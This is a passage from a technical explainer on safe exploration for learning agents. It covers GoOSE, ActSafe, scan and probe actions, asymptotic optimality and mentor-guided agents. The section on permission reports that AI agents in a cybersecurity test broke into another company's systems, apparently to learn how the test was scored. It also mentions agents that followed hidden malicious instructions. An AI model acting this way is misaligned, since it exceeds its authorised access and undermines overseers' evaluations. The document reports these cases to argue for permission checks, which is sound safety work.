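Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on finding a safe route to a goal. In 800 artificial grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 squares, it needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. They also ran 64 simulated Mars missions, with four pairs of start and goal points on each of 16 maps. The comparison included SEO, a 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues that tries to explore efficiently. The table gives averages as a percentage of SafeMDP's results.

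| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a route | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration path | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP can't direct its exploration toward a goal, so GoOSE's advantage over it mostly reflects the waste of exploring everything when the agent has only one destination. SEO is a harder test for GoOSE, which needed somewhat fewer measurements but traveled about 18 times as far while exploring. For a rover that senses quickly but moves slowly, SEO might be the better choice, although it isn't guaranteed to find a route when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could travel less by ranking states far from the agent lower.

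### Planning whole trajectories

A grid of cells describes a car poorly because a car has momentum and can't turn on the spot. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) consider a vehicle with known equations of motion that moves among unknown obstacles. As in SafeMDP, the vehicle must be able to reach every measuring point and return from it.

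Their basic rule is less strict than SafeMDP's. The vehicle may measure at any safe point where the interval between the bounds is at least ε wide. To see why this is enough, let wᵢ be the width at the i-th point just before the vehicle measures there. Each wᵢ is at least ε, and the information available from n measurements limits the sum of their squares:

n · ε² ≤ w₁² + … + wₙ² ≤ 8 · c² · Iₙ / ln(1 + 1/ν²)

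For the usual kernels, c² · Iₙ grows more slowly than n, so the left side would eventually exceed the right. The vehicle must therefore run out of points to measure after a finite number of steps, and by then its estimate of the margin is accurate to within ε everywhere in its safe set. Unlike SafeMDP's limit, this limit on steps doesn't depend on the number of states, so dividing the floor more finely doesn't raise it.

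The looser rule suits a vehicle that cannot jump to the most uncertain point. On the walkway, with ε = 0.8, a robot driving from cell 6 to cell 8 may stop and measure cell 7 on the way. But it may also go back to cell 2, since the rule does not require a measurement to be useful. Prajapat and colleagues therefore add improvements in their full algorithm, SageMPC, which uses a Lipschitz constant to enlarge the safe set, explores only what it needs to reach a goal, and replans as soon as it has new information. They demonstrate it with a model of a car among unknown obstacles.

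#### When the agent doesn't know how it moves

ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, handles the opposite situation. The designer knows which states are costly, such as those in which a robot hits something, but not how the robot's actions will move it. ActSafe therefore selects a whole policy for each episode:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far, and keep the set of models that are still plausible.
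2. For each policy, find the plausible model that predicts the highest expected cost. Rule out the policy if this cost is above the limit.
3. From the remaining policies, choose the one expected to pass through the places where the model is most uncertain. For this step, use the plausible model that predicts the most uncertainty along the way.
4. Run the policy for one episode and add the results to the data.
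5. After a fixed number of episodes, replace uncertainty with the task's own reward, but keep the safety condition.

Suppose a robot is allowed at most 0.1 expected collisions per episode, and three models are plausible. The models predict 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 collisions for a route past a loading bay, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20 for a route down a ramp. The robot would learn twice as much from the ramp. A program that used the average prediction would choose the ramp, because its average of 0.08 is within the limit. ActSafe chooses the loading bay, because one plausible model predicts more collisions on the ramp than the limit allows.

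The condition limits the *expected* cost of a policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the condition. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it could certify. However, the number of episodes the proof requires is very large. It grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

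In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with Gaussian processes as models. Each explorer had ten episodes to learn how the system moved, then used its model to swing the pendulum or the pole upright. ActSafe broke no safety limits while exploring. OPAX, which seeks out uncertainty without any safety condition, did break them, as did a version of ActSafe that used only the model's average predictions. ActSafe and OPAX both covered the possible states of the pendulum well, so the safety condition did not prevent broad exploration in that task. But ActSafe's final performance was lower than that of the other two explorers, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism about safety.

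For robots that learn from camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and uses the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Untrained networks can't predict which actions are safe, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without any safety penalty. The proof doesn't cover this stage, and a real robot would need a supervised place for it. Afterwards, in navigation tasks averaged over ten runs, ActSafe violated the limits much less than three established safe-learning methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, achieved slightly more reward.

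In a task that rewarded the agent only for swinging a pole upright, As and colleagues also tested a random explorer. Its data did not produce a good enough model, and it performed worse than ActSafe, as did an agent that pursued only the task reward. An agent that added a bonus for uncertainty to its reward learned something useful, but less than ActSafe.

### The rules side by side

All the rules in the table need a seed set and a model with valid bounds. Their guarantees hold with high probability and only under those assumptions.

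| Rule | What else it needs to know | What it guarantees | What it wastes effort on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Where each action leads, and a Lipschitz constant | No unsafe states, and full exploration of what it can certify | Regions the task doesn't need, and travel between distant measurements |
| Information-theoretic safe exploration | How noisy each measurement is | No unsafe settings, and full exploration if the number of settings is finite | Regions the task doesn't need, and a difficult search over pairs of points |
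| GoOSE | The same as SafeMDP, plus a planner and a ranking | The same worst case as SafeMDP | Travel, and targets that turn out to be out of reach |
| Any point with an interval at least ε wide | The equations of motion | No unsafe states, and a limit on measurements that does not depend on the grid | Places where a measurement can't enlarge the safe set |
| ActSafe | Which states are costly, and how quickly costs and motion can change | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, and a policy close to the best it can certify | Learning about movements the task doesn't use |

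SafeOpt is similar to SafeMDP, except that it can test a safe option without moving through other states to reach it. The guarantees do not cover most of the experiments, which used simpler bounds or approximate models.

### What caution leaves unexplored

The main objection to these rules is that they keep the agent out of places that are both safe and useful, and experiments support it. In the Mars experiment, SafeMDP left out some safe moves near the crater because it would have needed more data to certify them. It also excluded every slope between 25 and 30 degrees, although the rover could have climbed them. In the random problems of Bottero and colleagues, a program without safety limits found higher scores than any that those with limits could safely reach, but its average rate of safety violations was 0.379, compared with 0.001 for SafeOpt.

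One reply to the complaint that the algorithm is too cautious is that no agent following the same safety conditions could reach the unexplored places, so going further would mean taking a risk. But the assumptions behind those conditions may themselves be too cautious. The places an agent can certify as safe depend on the Lipschitz constant, the kernel and the threshold, and a designer who sets all three cautiously may keep the agent out of most of a safe building.

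GoOSE is instead based on the idea that an agent seldom needs the whole safe area. If a safe route leads to the goal, the agent doesn't need to certify the rest. This only helps when the goal is inside the area the agent can certify as safe.

According to As and colleagues, cautious agents often do badly because they pursue reward too early and never enlarge their safe set. In three navigation tasks where the agent got no reward until it reached its goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that sought only reward, and exceeded the safety limit once. They also criticise the popular shortcut of letting an ordinary learner choose freely and correcting any unsafe action just before the robot carries it out. The corrections keep the robot safe but can make its exploration arbitrarily bad.

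When a closed region matters, the remaining way to open it is to get better information from outside the exploration. In the earlier example, where L was 1 per metre, a margin of 0.9 in cell 2 was too low to open cell 3. If an engineer can show from the construction drawings that the margin falls by at most 0.5 per metre, cell 3 has a guaranteed margin of nearly 0.4 and the robot may enter.

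## Using scan and probe actions before committing

On the raised walkway, the danger lies in where the robot stands, and measuring the floor changes nothing. Many other actions change the environment in the course of revealing something about it. A robot can't feel how heavy a box is without pushing or lifting it, and a software agent often can't be sure what a script does without running it. A cautious agent therefore needs to sort its actions by what they do to the world:

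- A scan yields an observation and is meant to leave the environment as it was.
- A probe makes a small change that the agent can reverse, to see how the environment responds.
- A commitment ends exploration or cannot be undone.

A robot scans when it measures distances with a laser, and probes when it pushes an object a centimetre to see whether it slides or tips. A software agent scans when it lists the files in a folder or reads a database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. A dry run, in which a program reports the changes it would make without making them, is also a scan. Running the program on a copy of the database is a probe, because it changes the copy, which the agent can throw away.

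For the dock robot, opening a room door is a probe. The robot commits when it stops searching and drives into a room to dock, or when it goes through the end door.

### Matching the names

Researchers and programmers use many other names for these actions. "Observe" and "query" usually mean a scan. "Verify" describes a purpose, and an agent can verify a belief with either a scan or a probe. A unit test runs one piece of code on known inputs, so it is a probe if the code runs in a disposable environment, but it could be a commitment if it runs against a live database.

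Two classifications for software agents make finer distinctions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five.

| Kind of action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Idempotent | No effect | Reading a file |
| Probe | Reversible | Restorable | Creating a file that the agent can delete |
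| Between probe and commitment | Compensable | Compensable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Commitment | Irreversible | Hard to recover, or irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file |

For compensable actions, Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the agent ask first or use a pre-approved budget. An action is "hard to recover" when recovery requires help from a person or an outside organisation, so an agent working alone is effectively committed once it takes one.

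The word "idempotent" can mislead because programmers normally use it for any action that has the same result whether it happens once or twice, which includes deleting a web page. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, lists deletion as idempotent but not safe. An agent allowed to take any idempotent action in this sense could therefore delete things. The web term for a scan is a "safe" request. A draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, classes two kinds of request, GET and QUERY, as safe.

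Ready-made probes seem to be rare in software. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that language-model agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They labelled 62% as having no effect, 21% as irreversible, and only 6%, or 31 tools, as restorable. That last count may be too high, because when Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31, with suggestions from an AI system, he put only two tools in the restorable class. His ratings matched the original labels in 75 of 148 cases, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that a designer who wants an agent to probe will usually have to provide the means, such as a copy to experiment on or a backup to restore.

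Zhai and colleagues give a reason to delay commitments even when they look right. If a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, the agent can ignore its scans and reverse its probes, but it has to offset compensable actions and cannot undo irreversible ones. No planning method can avoid this once the agent has acted. An agent that finds out its own belief was wrong is in much the same position.

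### The dock robot's second step

Suppose the dock robot's first scan pointed to rooms 1 to 4, so each of those rooms now has a probability of 22.5% and each of the others 2.5%.

A second scan would point to the same half with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its result is therefore more predictable than the first scan's, with an entropy of 0.680 bits instead of 1. Noise still accounts for 0.469 bits, which leaves an expected information gain of only 0.211 bits for 1 unit of battery.

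Opening a door involves no noise. The robot finds the dock behind a favoured door with a probability of 22.5%, so the expected gain is the entropy of that yes-or-no question:

−0.225 · log₂ 0.225 − 0.775 · log₂ 0.775 = 0.769 bits

Probing a favoured door uses 2 units of battery and yields 0.385 bits per unit. The robot should switch from scanning to probing, and it should choose a favoured door because any of the other four would yield only 0.084 bits per unit.

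The table continues the calculation for a robot that keeps finding empty rooms.

| Rooms found empty after the first scan | Another scan, bits per unit | Next favoured door, bits per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.385 |
| Room 1 | 0.259 | 0.435 |
| Rooms 1 and 2 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Rooms 1, 2 and 3 | 0.462 | 0.445 |

After three empty rooms, the robot has reason to doubt its first scan, and a new scan would give slightly more information per unit than opening door 4. But that scan alone wouldn't help the robot choose a door. If it favoured rooms 1 to 4 again, room 4 would be the best guess. If it favoured the other half, the five remaining rooms would be equally likely, and door 4 would be as good a choice as any. The robot should therefore open door 4 now unless it is prepared to scan at least twice more.

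A robot that scans once and then opens doors in order of probability uses 6.8 units of battery on average to find the dock, compared with 9 if it opens doors without scanning. If it always scans twice first, it uses 7.8 units on average, because the second scan doesn't reduce the average number of doors it has to open. Bits per unit is a good guide to when to switch from scanning to probing, but following it can lead the robot to make a scan that doesn't change what it does next.

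### Pushing a ball to learn how it moves

The dock robot can calculate these values exactly because it knows how accurate its scanner is and what opening a door will show. A robot that pushes an unfamiliar object has to estimate what it will learn from a push while it is still learning how the object moves.

Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*, gave a robot arm the task of pushing a ball up a tilted table into a target zone. The robot could sense where its gripper and the ball were and how fast they were moving. It didn't know how the ball would respond to a push or where the target was, and it got a reward only when the ball was in the zone.

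The robot's belief consisted of five neural networks, each of which predicted the next state and the reward. The planner looked for a sequence of movements with a high total of expected reward and expected information gain. To estimate the information gain from a sequence, it took these steps:

1. Have one network generate a possible course of events for the planned movements.
2. Calculate how probable those events are according to that network, and how probable they are on average according to the others.
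3. Subtract the logarithm of the second number from the logarithm of the first.
4. Repeat this for each network and take the average.

The estimate is high when each network predicts events to which the others assign low probability, because observing what happens would then show which networks are wrong.

In simulation, Schneider and colleagues compared this method with three established learning programs that had no reward for information. None of the three found the target, but the information-seeking robot found it consistently. It also solved a harder version, with holes that trapped the ball, in all but one run.

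The real robot learned without practice in simulation. After 5,000 steps, it had not yet found the target, but it was learning to balance the ball on its finger and move it around the table. It got no reward for balancing, but a dropped ball stayed out of reach until the episode ended, and without the ball the robot could learn nothing more about the table. After 30,000 steps, it had learned how to get the reward, and after 150,000, or about 21 hours, it could repeatedly hold the ball at the target.

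This is good evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are hard to find. It doesn't show that this estimate of information gain is better than others, because none of the competing programs sought information. The test on the real robot included no competing program.

The experiment also depended on resetting the ball. The 150,000 steps were divided into 5,000 episodes, and each began with the ball within reach, however the last had ended. Every push could serve as a probe because the next reset undid its effects. The method has no safe set, so a robot using it to learn to push glass bottles would probably break many of them before it learned.

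### Pushing objects that might tip over

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety limit to pushing. The robot has to move its gripper across a table of containers that look the same but differ in weight and balance. It can't go around them, so it has to push at least one without tipping any by more than 18 degrees.

The method extends GoOSE, the goal-directed algorithm described in the previous section, to movements whose results are partly random. It was tested on a grid with dangerous areas, where the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time. The method reached the goal safely in all 80 trials, while a version of GoOSE that assumed its moves would work entered a dangerous area in 65% of trials.

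For the containers, the robot works with a danger score for each one:

danger = tipping angle + 1 / (1/5 + distance)

The second term is 5 when the robot touches the container and falls as the robot moves away. If the gripper tips the container to 18 degrees, the score is therefore 23, which is the limit. The tipping angle alone would give no warning because it would be zero until contact. The distance term makes the score rise gradually as the robot approaches, which makes the score easier for a Gaussian process to predict.

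The robot moves one centimetre at a time and measures the score as it goes. It uses a separate Gaussian process for each container and records each measurement by the gripper's position relative to that container, so the data stay useful after the container moves. Before each step, the robot calculates an upper bound on every container's score, allowing for random variation in where the step will take it. It takes the step only if the highest of these bounds is within the limit.

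Suppose the robot predicts a score of 14 after its next push, with a standard deviation of 6. If the bounds are set two standard deviations from the prediction, the upper bound is 26, which is over the limit, so the robot isn't allowed to push. If it runs out of useful places to measure, the program narrows the bounds by 1% and tries again, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. At 1.5, the upper bound is 23 and the push is allowed. If the robot's predictions are accurate, the highest chance of exceeding the limit that the program accepts has risen from about 2% to 7%. Narrowing the bounds trades safety for progress, and a designer who doesn't want that can fix the width.

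Shinde and colleagues ran 55 simulated trials with 11 arrangements of containers. In the comparison method, the robot made no allowance for randomness.

| Allowance for randomness | Reached the goal safely | Broke the safety limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| Smaller | 45 | 2 | 8 |
| Larger | 42 | 0 | 13 |

The allowance made a large difference, but the results do not show which amount is safer. A robot that broke the limit in 5% of trials would still have about a 6% chance of completing 55 trials without a violation. Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm, which pushed between Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam. It got across in both arrangements they tested, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

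The method ignores collisions between containers. It also gives up the guarantee of returnability, because a container the robot has moved may block its way back. The containers stay where the robot pushes them, which does no harm here because only tipping counts as damage. If someone had arranged the containers in a particular order, the same pushes would ruin that order without changing the danger score. Whether a push counts as a probe therefore depends on which changes the designer cares about.

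### Scans that change something

A designer can't rely on an action's name to tell whether it is a scan. On the web, a request to read a page should never place an order, but MDN points out that the web server can't enforce this, so it is up to whoever wrote the application.

Labels on agents' tools have the same weakness. Among the tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, developers had labelled 292 as read-only, but Waghmare and Sufi's draft classification rated ten of these as irreversible. Database commands that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can call functions that do more than read. During Sufi's review, the AI system suggested rating a tool for searching web pages as having no effect because it missed an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

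A scan can also leak information. When an agent requests a web page, the address can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of agents that had followed malicious instructions hidden in their data, and identified the harmful action in 29 runs. Requiring human approval only before the agent writes something would have caught 18 of these actions. Also requiring it for web requests made after the agent has read data would have caught all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs, this broader rule would have raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. However, the recordings all came from a single language model, and the result depends on how Waghmare and Sufi classified web requests.

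### Probes that cannot be undone

An undo command doesn't make an action a probe. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An agent that posts a message and deletes it a minute later may fail the third condition.

Undoing an action can also erase other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else changed another paragraph, and the agent then restored the copy it had saved before its edit. This returned the file to its original state but erased the other person's change. Removing only the agent's own edit preserved that change. When both changes were on the same line, this safer procedure left the file alone for a person to sort out.

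Whether an undo works can also depend on details the agent may not know. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. An agent that plans to rely on an undo should first try it on something disposable, under the same conditions.

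Before an agent experiments on what it believes is a copy, it needs to run a scan to confirm that the copy shares nothing with the original. The coding agent at PocketOS, by its own account, never checked this.

### Permission as part of safety

An action can be wrong even if it changes nothing. Reading a stranger's mail, for example, is only a scan by the definitions above. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an outside evaluation group, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

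An agent that maximises expected information gain over everything it can technically reach could do the same. The definition of a safe action therefore needs a condition about permission beside the one about harm and reversibility:

a ∈ Safeₜ only if the agent has permission for a, and P(no serious harm, and a way back | a) ≥ δ

Reversibility and authorisation are independent conditions. An agent may be authorised to delete a database even though the deletion can't be undone. Reading another company's files may be reversible, because it changes nothing, and still be unauthorised. The agent also can't gain permission by learning more. It can measure whether a floor is strong enough to cross, but only someone with the right to decide can grant it access to a system.

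Asking for permission interrupts people, though. Under the stricter approval rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested, only 119 of 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without a request. Most of the requests concerned changes rather than scans, so a designer could reduce them by authorising groups of low-risk actions in advance.

An agent can sometimes learn what a forbidden action would reveal by taking only permitted ones. Suppose room 3 in the dock robot's building is a private office that the robot may not open. It can open the other seven doors, and if it finds no dock, the dock must be in room 3. The robot can then ask someone to let it in.

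## Exploring when no action is known to be safe

The robot on the raised walkway could start exploring because the builders had checked two cells. Suppose an agent has no such seed set and faces two identical doors. One leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't go back through either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent that always takes the left door fails if that door leads to low reward, and an agent that tosses a coin fails half the time whichever door is the good one. More computation doesn't help, because the agent can learn which door is good only after it has chosen.

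Researchers get around the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, by giving it some knowledge in advance, or by letting it ask for help. Plaut and colleagues point out that judging an agent only by how well it acts from its current state is a less obvious version of the first assumption. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

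### Optimal in the long run

Asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011, is a standard of this kind. It applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Such an environment may hide part of its state, change its rules or never return to the same state. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions one that gives a reward only when the agent correctly says whether the current step number is prime.

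Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives less weight to later ones. With a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, the value of policy π after the history hₜ is

V(π, hₜ) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …]

Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that anyone who knew the environment could achieve from the same history. The two forms of asymptotic optimality are:

- Strong: V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) goes to zero with probability 1, in every computable environment.
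- Weak: the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1, in every computable environment.

Suppose one lever pays out two thirds of the time and another one third. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in a million steps. That meets the weak standard for this environment but fails the strong one, because the agent's value drops by the same amount at every power of two. An agent that pulls the worse lever with probability 1/t at step t does so about 14 times in a million steps and meets both standards. It never stops exploring for good, but its probability of exploring at any given step approaches zero, which is possible only for an agent that makes some choices at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, cite a proof that no deterministic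 policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

### Why epsilon-greedy isn't enough

An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 1/t also explores forever with shrinking probability, and in ordinary Markov decision processes epsilon-greedy exploration can be asymptotically optimal. It fails in general environments because an opportunity may be available only at steps when the agent is unlikely to explore. Suppose a hatch with a large reward behind it is unlocked only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent acts randomly at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. It has a 29% chance of never acting randomly while the hatch is unlocked.

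Rewards that need several unfamiliar actions in a row are also a problem. The chance of random draws at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)), and from step 2 onwards these chances add up to one half, so the agent will probably never make two random draws in a row after the first step. Shrinking ε more slowly still fails in other environments with rarer openings, and if ε doesn't shrink at all, the agent makes random mistakes forever.

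### Three agents that succeed

Thompson sampling draws an environment at random, weighted by the agent's belief in each one. The agent acts as if it were in that environment, then draws again, with longer and longer periods between draws. Its belief in the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment. If it draws one that wrongly predicts a higher reward, it pursues that reward and finds that it isn't there. Leike and colleagues, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. To show that the agent's total loss grows more slowly than time, they had to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

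A BayesExp agent normally maximises expected reward, but at every step it also calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it could expect to learn by acting purely to gain knowledge (Aslanides, *AIXIjs*, 2017). If this exceeds a threshold, which gradually shrinks to zero, the agent explores for its whole effective horizon. This is the period that carries nearly all the weight in its value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are both weakly asymptotically optimal.

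Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly optimal agent from the 2019 paper. It considers "expeditions", which are plans for learning as much as possible in m steps. At each step, the probability that it follows the m-step expedition that began k steps ago is

ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G(m, k) }

where G(m, k) is the expected information gain of that expedition when it began and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. When there is plenty to learn, Inq takes a one-step expedition half the time and follows any particular ten-step expedition with a probability of 1 in 1,100. It decides afresh at every step, so it very rarely completes a long one. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would repeatedly fall far below the optimal value.

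Inq's exploration fades because the amount it can learn is limited. An agent that starts with 3 bits of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than 3 bits in its lifetime, so it can't go on expecting half a bit from each new expedition. Once Inq expects to learn little from any expedition of a given length, it can predict the results of any course of action over that length. The proof requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing, which any constant γ below 1 provides, and a starting belief that gives the true environment a non-zero probability.

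No computer can run the full version of Inq. An approximate version did about as well as BayesExp in tests on 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids without traps. On the larger grid, it did better than Thompson sampling, which acted at random whenever the environment it sampled had a reward too far away to plan for.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues then asked what happens to such agents where traps exist. Their theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. They call an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability p. The event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, no such situation recurs. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1.

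Under that assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated.

The dock robot's end door, with its 5% chance of a fatal fall, shows how the proof works. We assume the robot never runs out of battery and can return to the door any number of times.

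1. Assume that the robot goes through the door 99 times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second building that is identical until the hundredth passage. After that passage, the robot gets the maximum reward forever.
3. A program can simulate the second building if it can simulate the first, so the robot has to be asymptotically optimal there too.
4. The robot never makes the hundredth passage, so both buildings look the same to it and it acts the same way in both.
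5. In the second building, the best possible value is 1 whenever the robot could go through the door. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays clearly below 1, so the gap never closes.
6. This contradicts step 3, so the robot can't stop at 99 passages. The same argument rules out any other number.

The robot must therefore keep going through the door forever. Its chance of surviving 100 passages is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, so it will eventually be destroyed unless it loses access to the door. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to courses of action with several steps by working up from shorter ones.

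A weakly optimal agent also tries everything infinitely often, provided the chance comes up in more than a vanishing fraction of steps.

The No Heaven assumption excludes environments in which the agent ends up with almost the maximum reward permanently, because such an agent loses nothing by not exploring. The maximum reward can still occur infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep the agent's value from approaching the maximum. A designer could try to escape the theorem by giving the agent the maximum reward forever, but this would effectively stop its behaviour from changing. Even that would not help with Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which keep trying everything whether or not permanent near-maximum reward is attainable.

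Exploring for information does not protect the robot. Inq would favor the end door because its expected information gain is 2.85 bits. Inq chooses its one-step expeditions without considering what the robot could no longer learn after a fall, whereas a far-sighted knowledge-seeking agent would take that loss into account.

### Whether to ask for asymptotic optimality

The theorem is one reason to avoid asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous places. Another is that the standard doesn't count past mistakes against an agent. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that destroys itself on its first step and gets zero reward forever is asymptotically optimal, since no later action could do any better.

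Asymptotic optimality is also too strict about the future, because it requires an agent to keep testing possibilities that it has every reason to think absurd. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

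An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may stop exploring. In an example from the 2020 paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the beginning raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing. It now assigns probability 102/103 to action 1 never giving a reward. The expected value of another try is at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455, which is below the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

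Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), discusses this behaviour, which Orseau calls the "good enough effect". If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out, but it also doesn't have to take every risk repeatedly. The agent still isn't safe just because it stops exploring, since it may take a fatal action early on if the expected reward is high enough.

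Two features of the theorem limit its practical implications. The proof depends on environments that turn into heaven after an arbitrary number of attempts. Exploration can end if a designer can justify leaving these out, as in the dock robot's belief with its eight candidate buildings, but that takes prior knowledge the agent in this section doesn't have. The word "incapacitated" also covers harmless cases. A robot in a workshop with nothing dangerous in it counts as incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, though it may be able to do everything its owner wants. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this for a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act.

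### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor might be a person or an existing program that the designer trusts. Mentee has a belief about the environment and another about how the mentor behaves, and it calculates how much both would change if the mentor took over for m steps. The probability that it hands over control is

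β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) }

The sum runs over all lengths m and all starting points k from 0 to m − 1 steps ago. G(m, k) is now the expected information gain from m steps under the mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over. Two results hold with probability 1:

- β goes to zero, so Mentee relies on the mentor less and less.
- In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

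The proofs assume the same kind of bounded horizon as Inq's, and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible. The reasoning is also similar. Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so it can eventually predict the results of following the mentor. If its own plan looked worse, it would follow the mentor instead.

The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each cell also had a 20% chance of holding a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, but none was within four moves of the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps, plus or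 minus 2.5 points. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps, as one would expect, since an agent that enters ten unfamiliar cells on such a grid has only an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

The mentor's knowledge of the traps gave Mentee a large advantage, and the comparison included no agent that asked the same mentor using a simpler rule. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for having a mentor than for Mentee's way of deciding when to ask.

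Mentee is not guaranteed to survive, either. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts on its own judgement, it may generalise wrongly and enter a trap. The second guarantee would still hold, because it is relative to a mentor in the same position, and a mentor in a trap couldn't do any better.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues close this gap by starting the mentor and the agent in the same state and letting each act independently for T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

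Having a mentor is not enough, because the agent also needs the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in the worst case an agent must either ask the mentor for help at a rate that never falls to zero or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

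A further assumption lets the agent apply advice to similar situations. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′ at distance d(s, s′),

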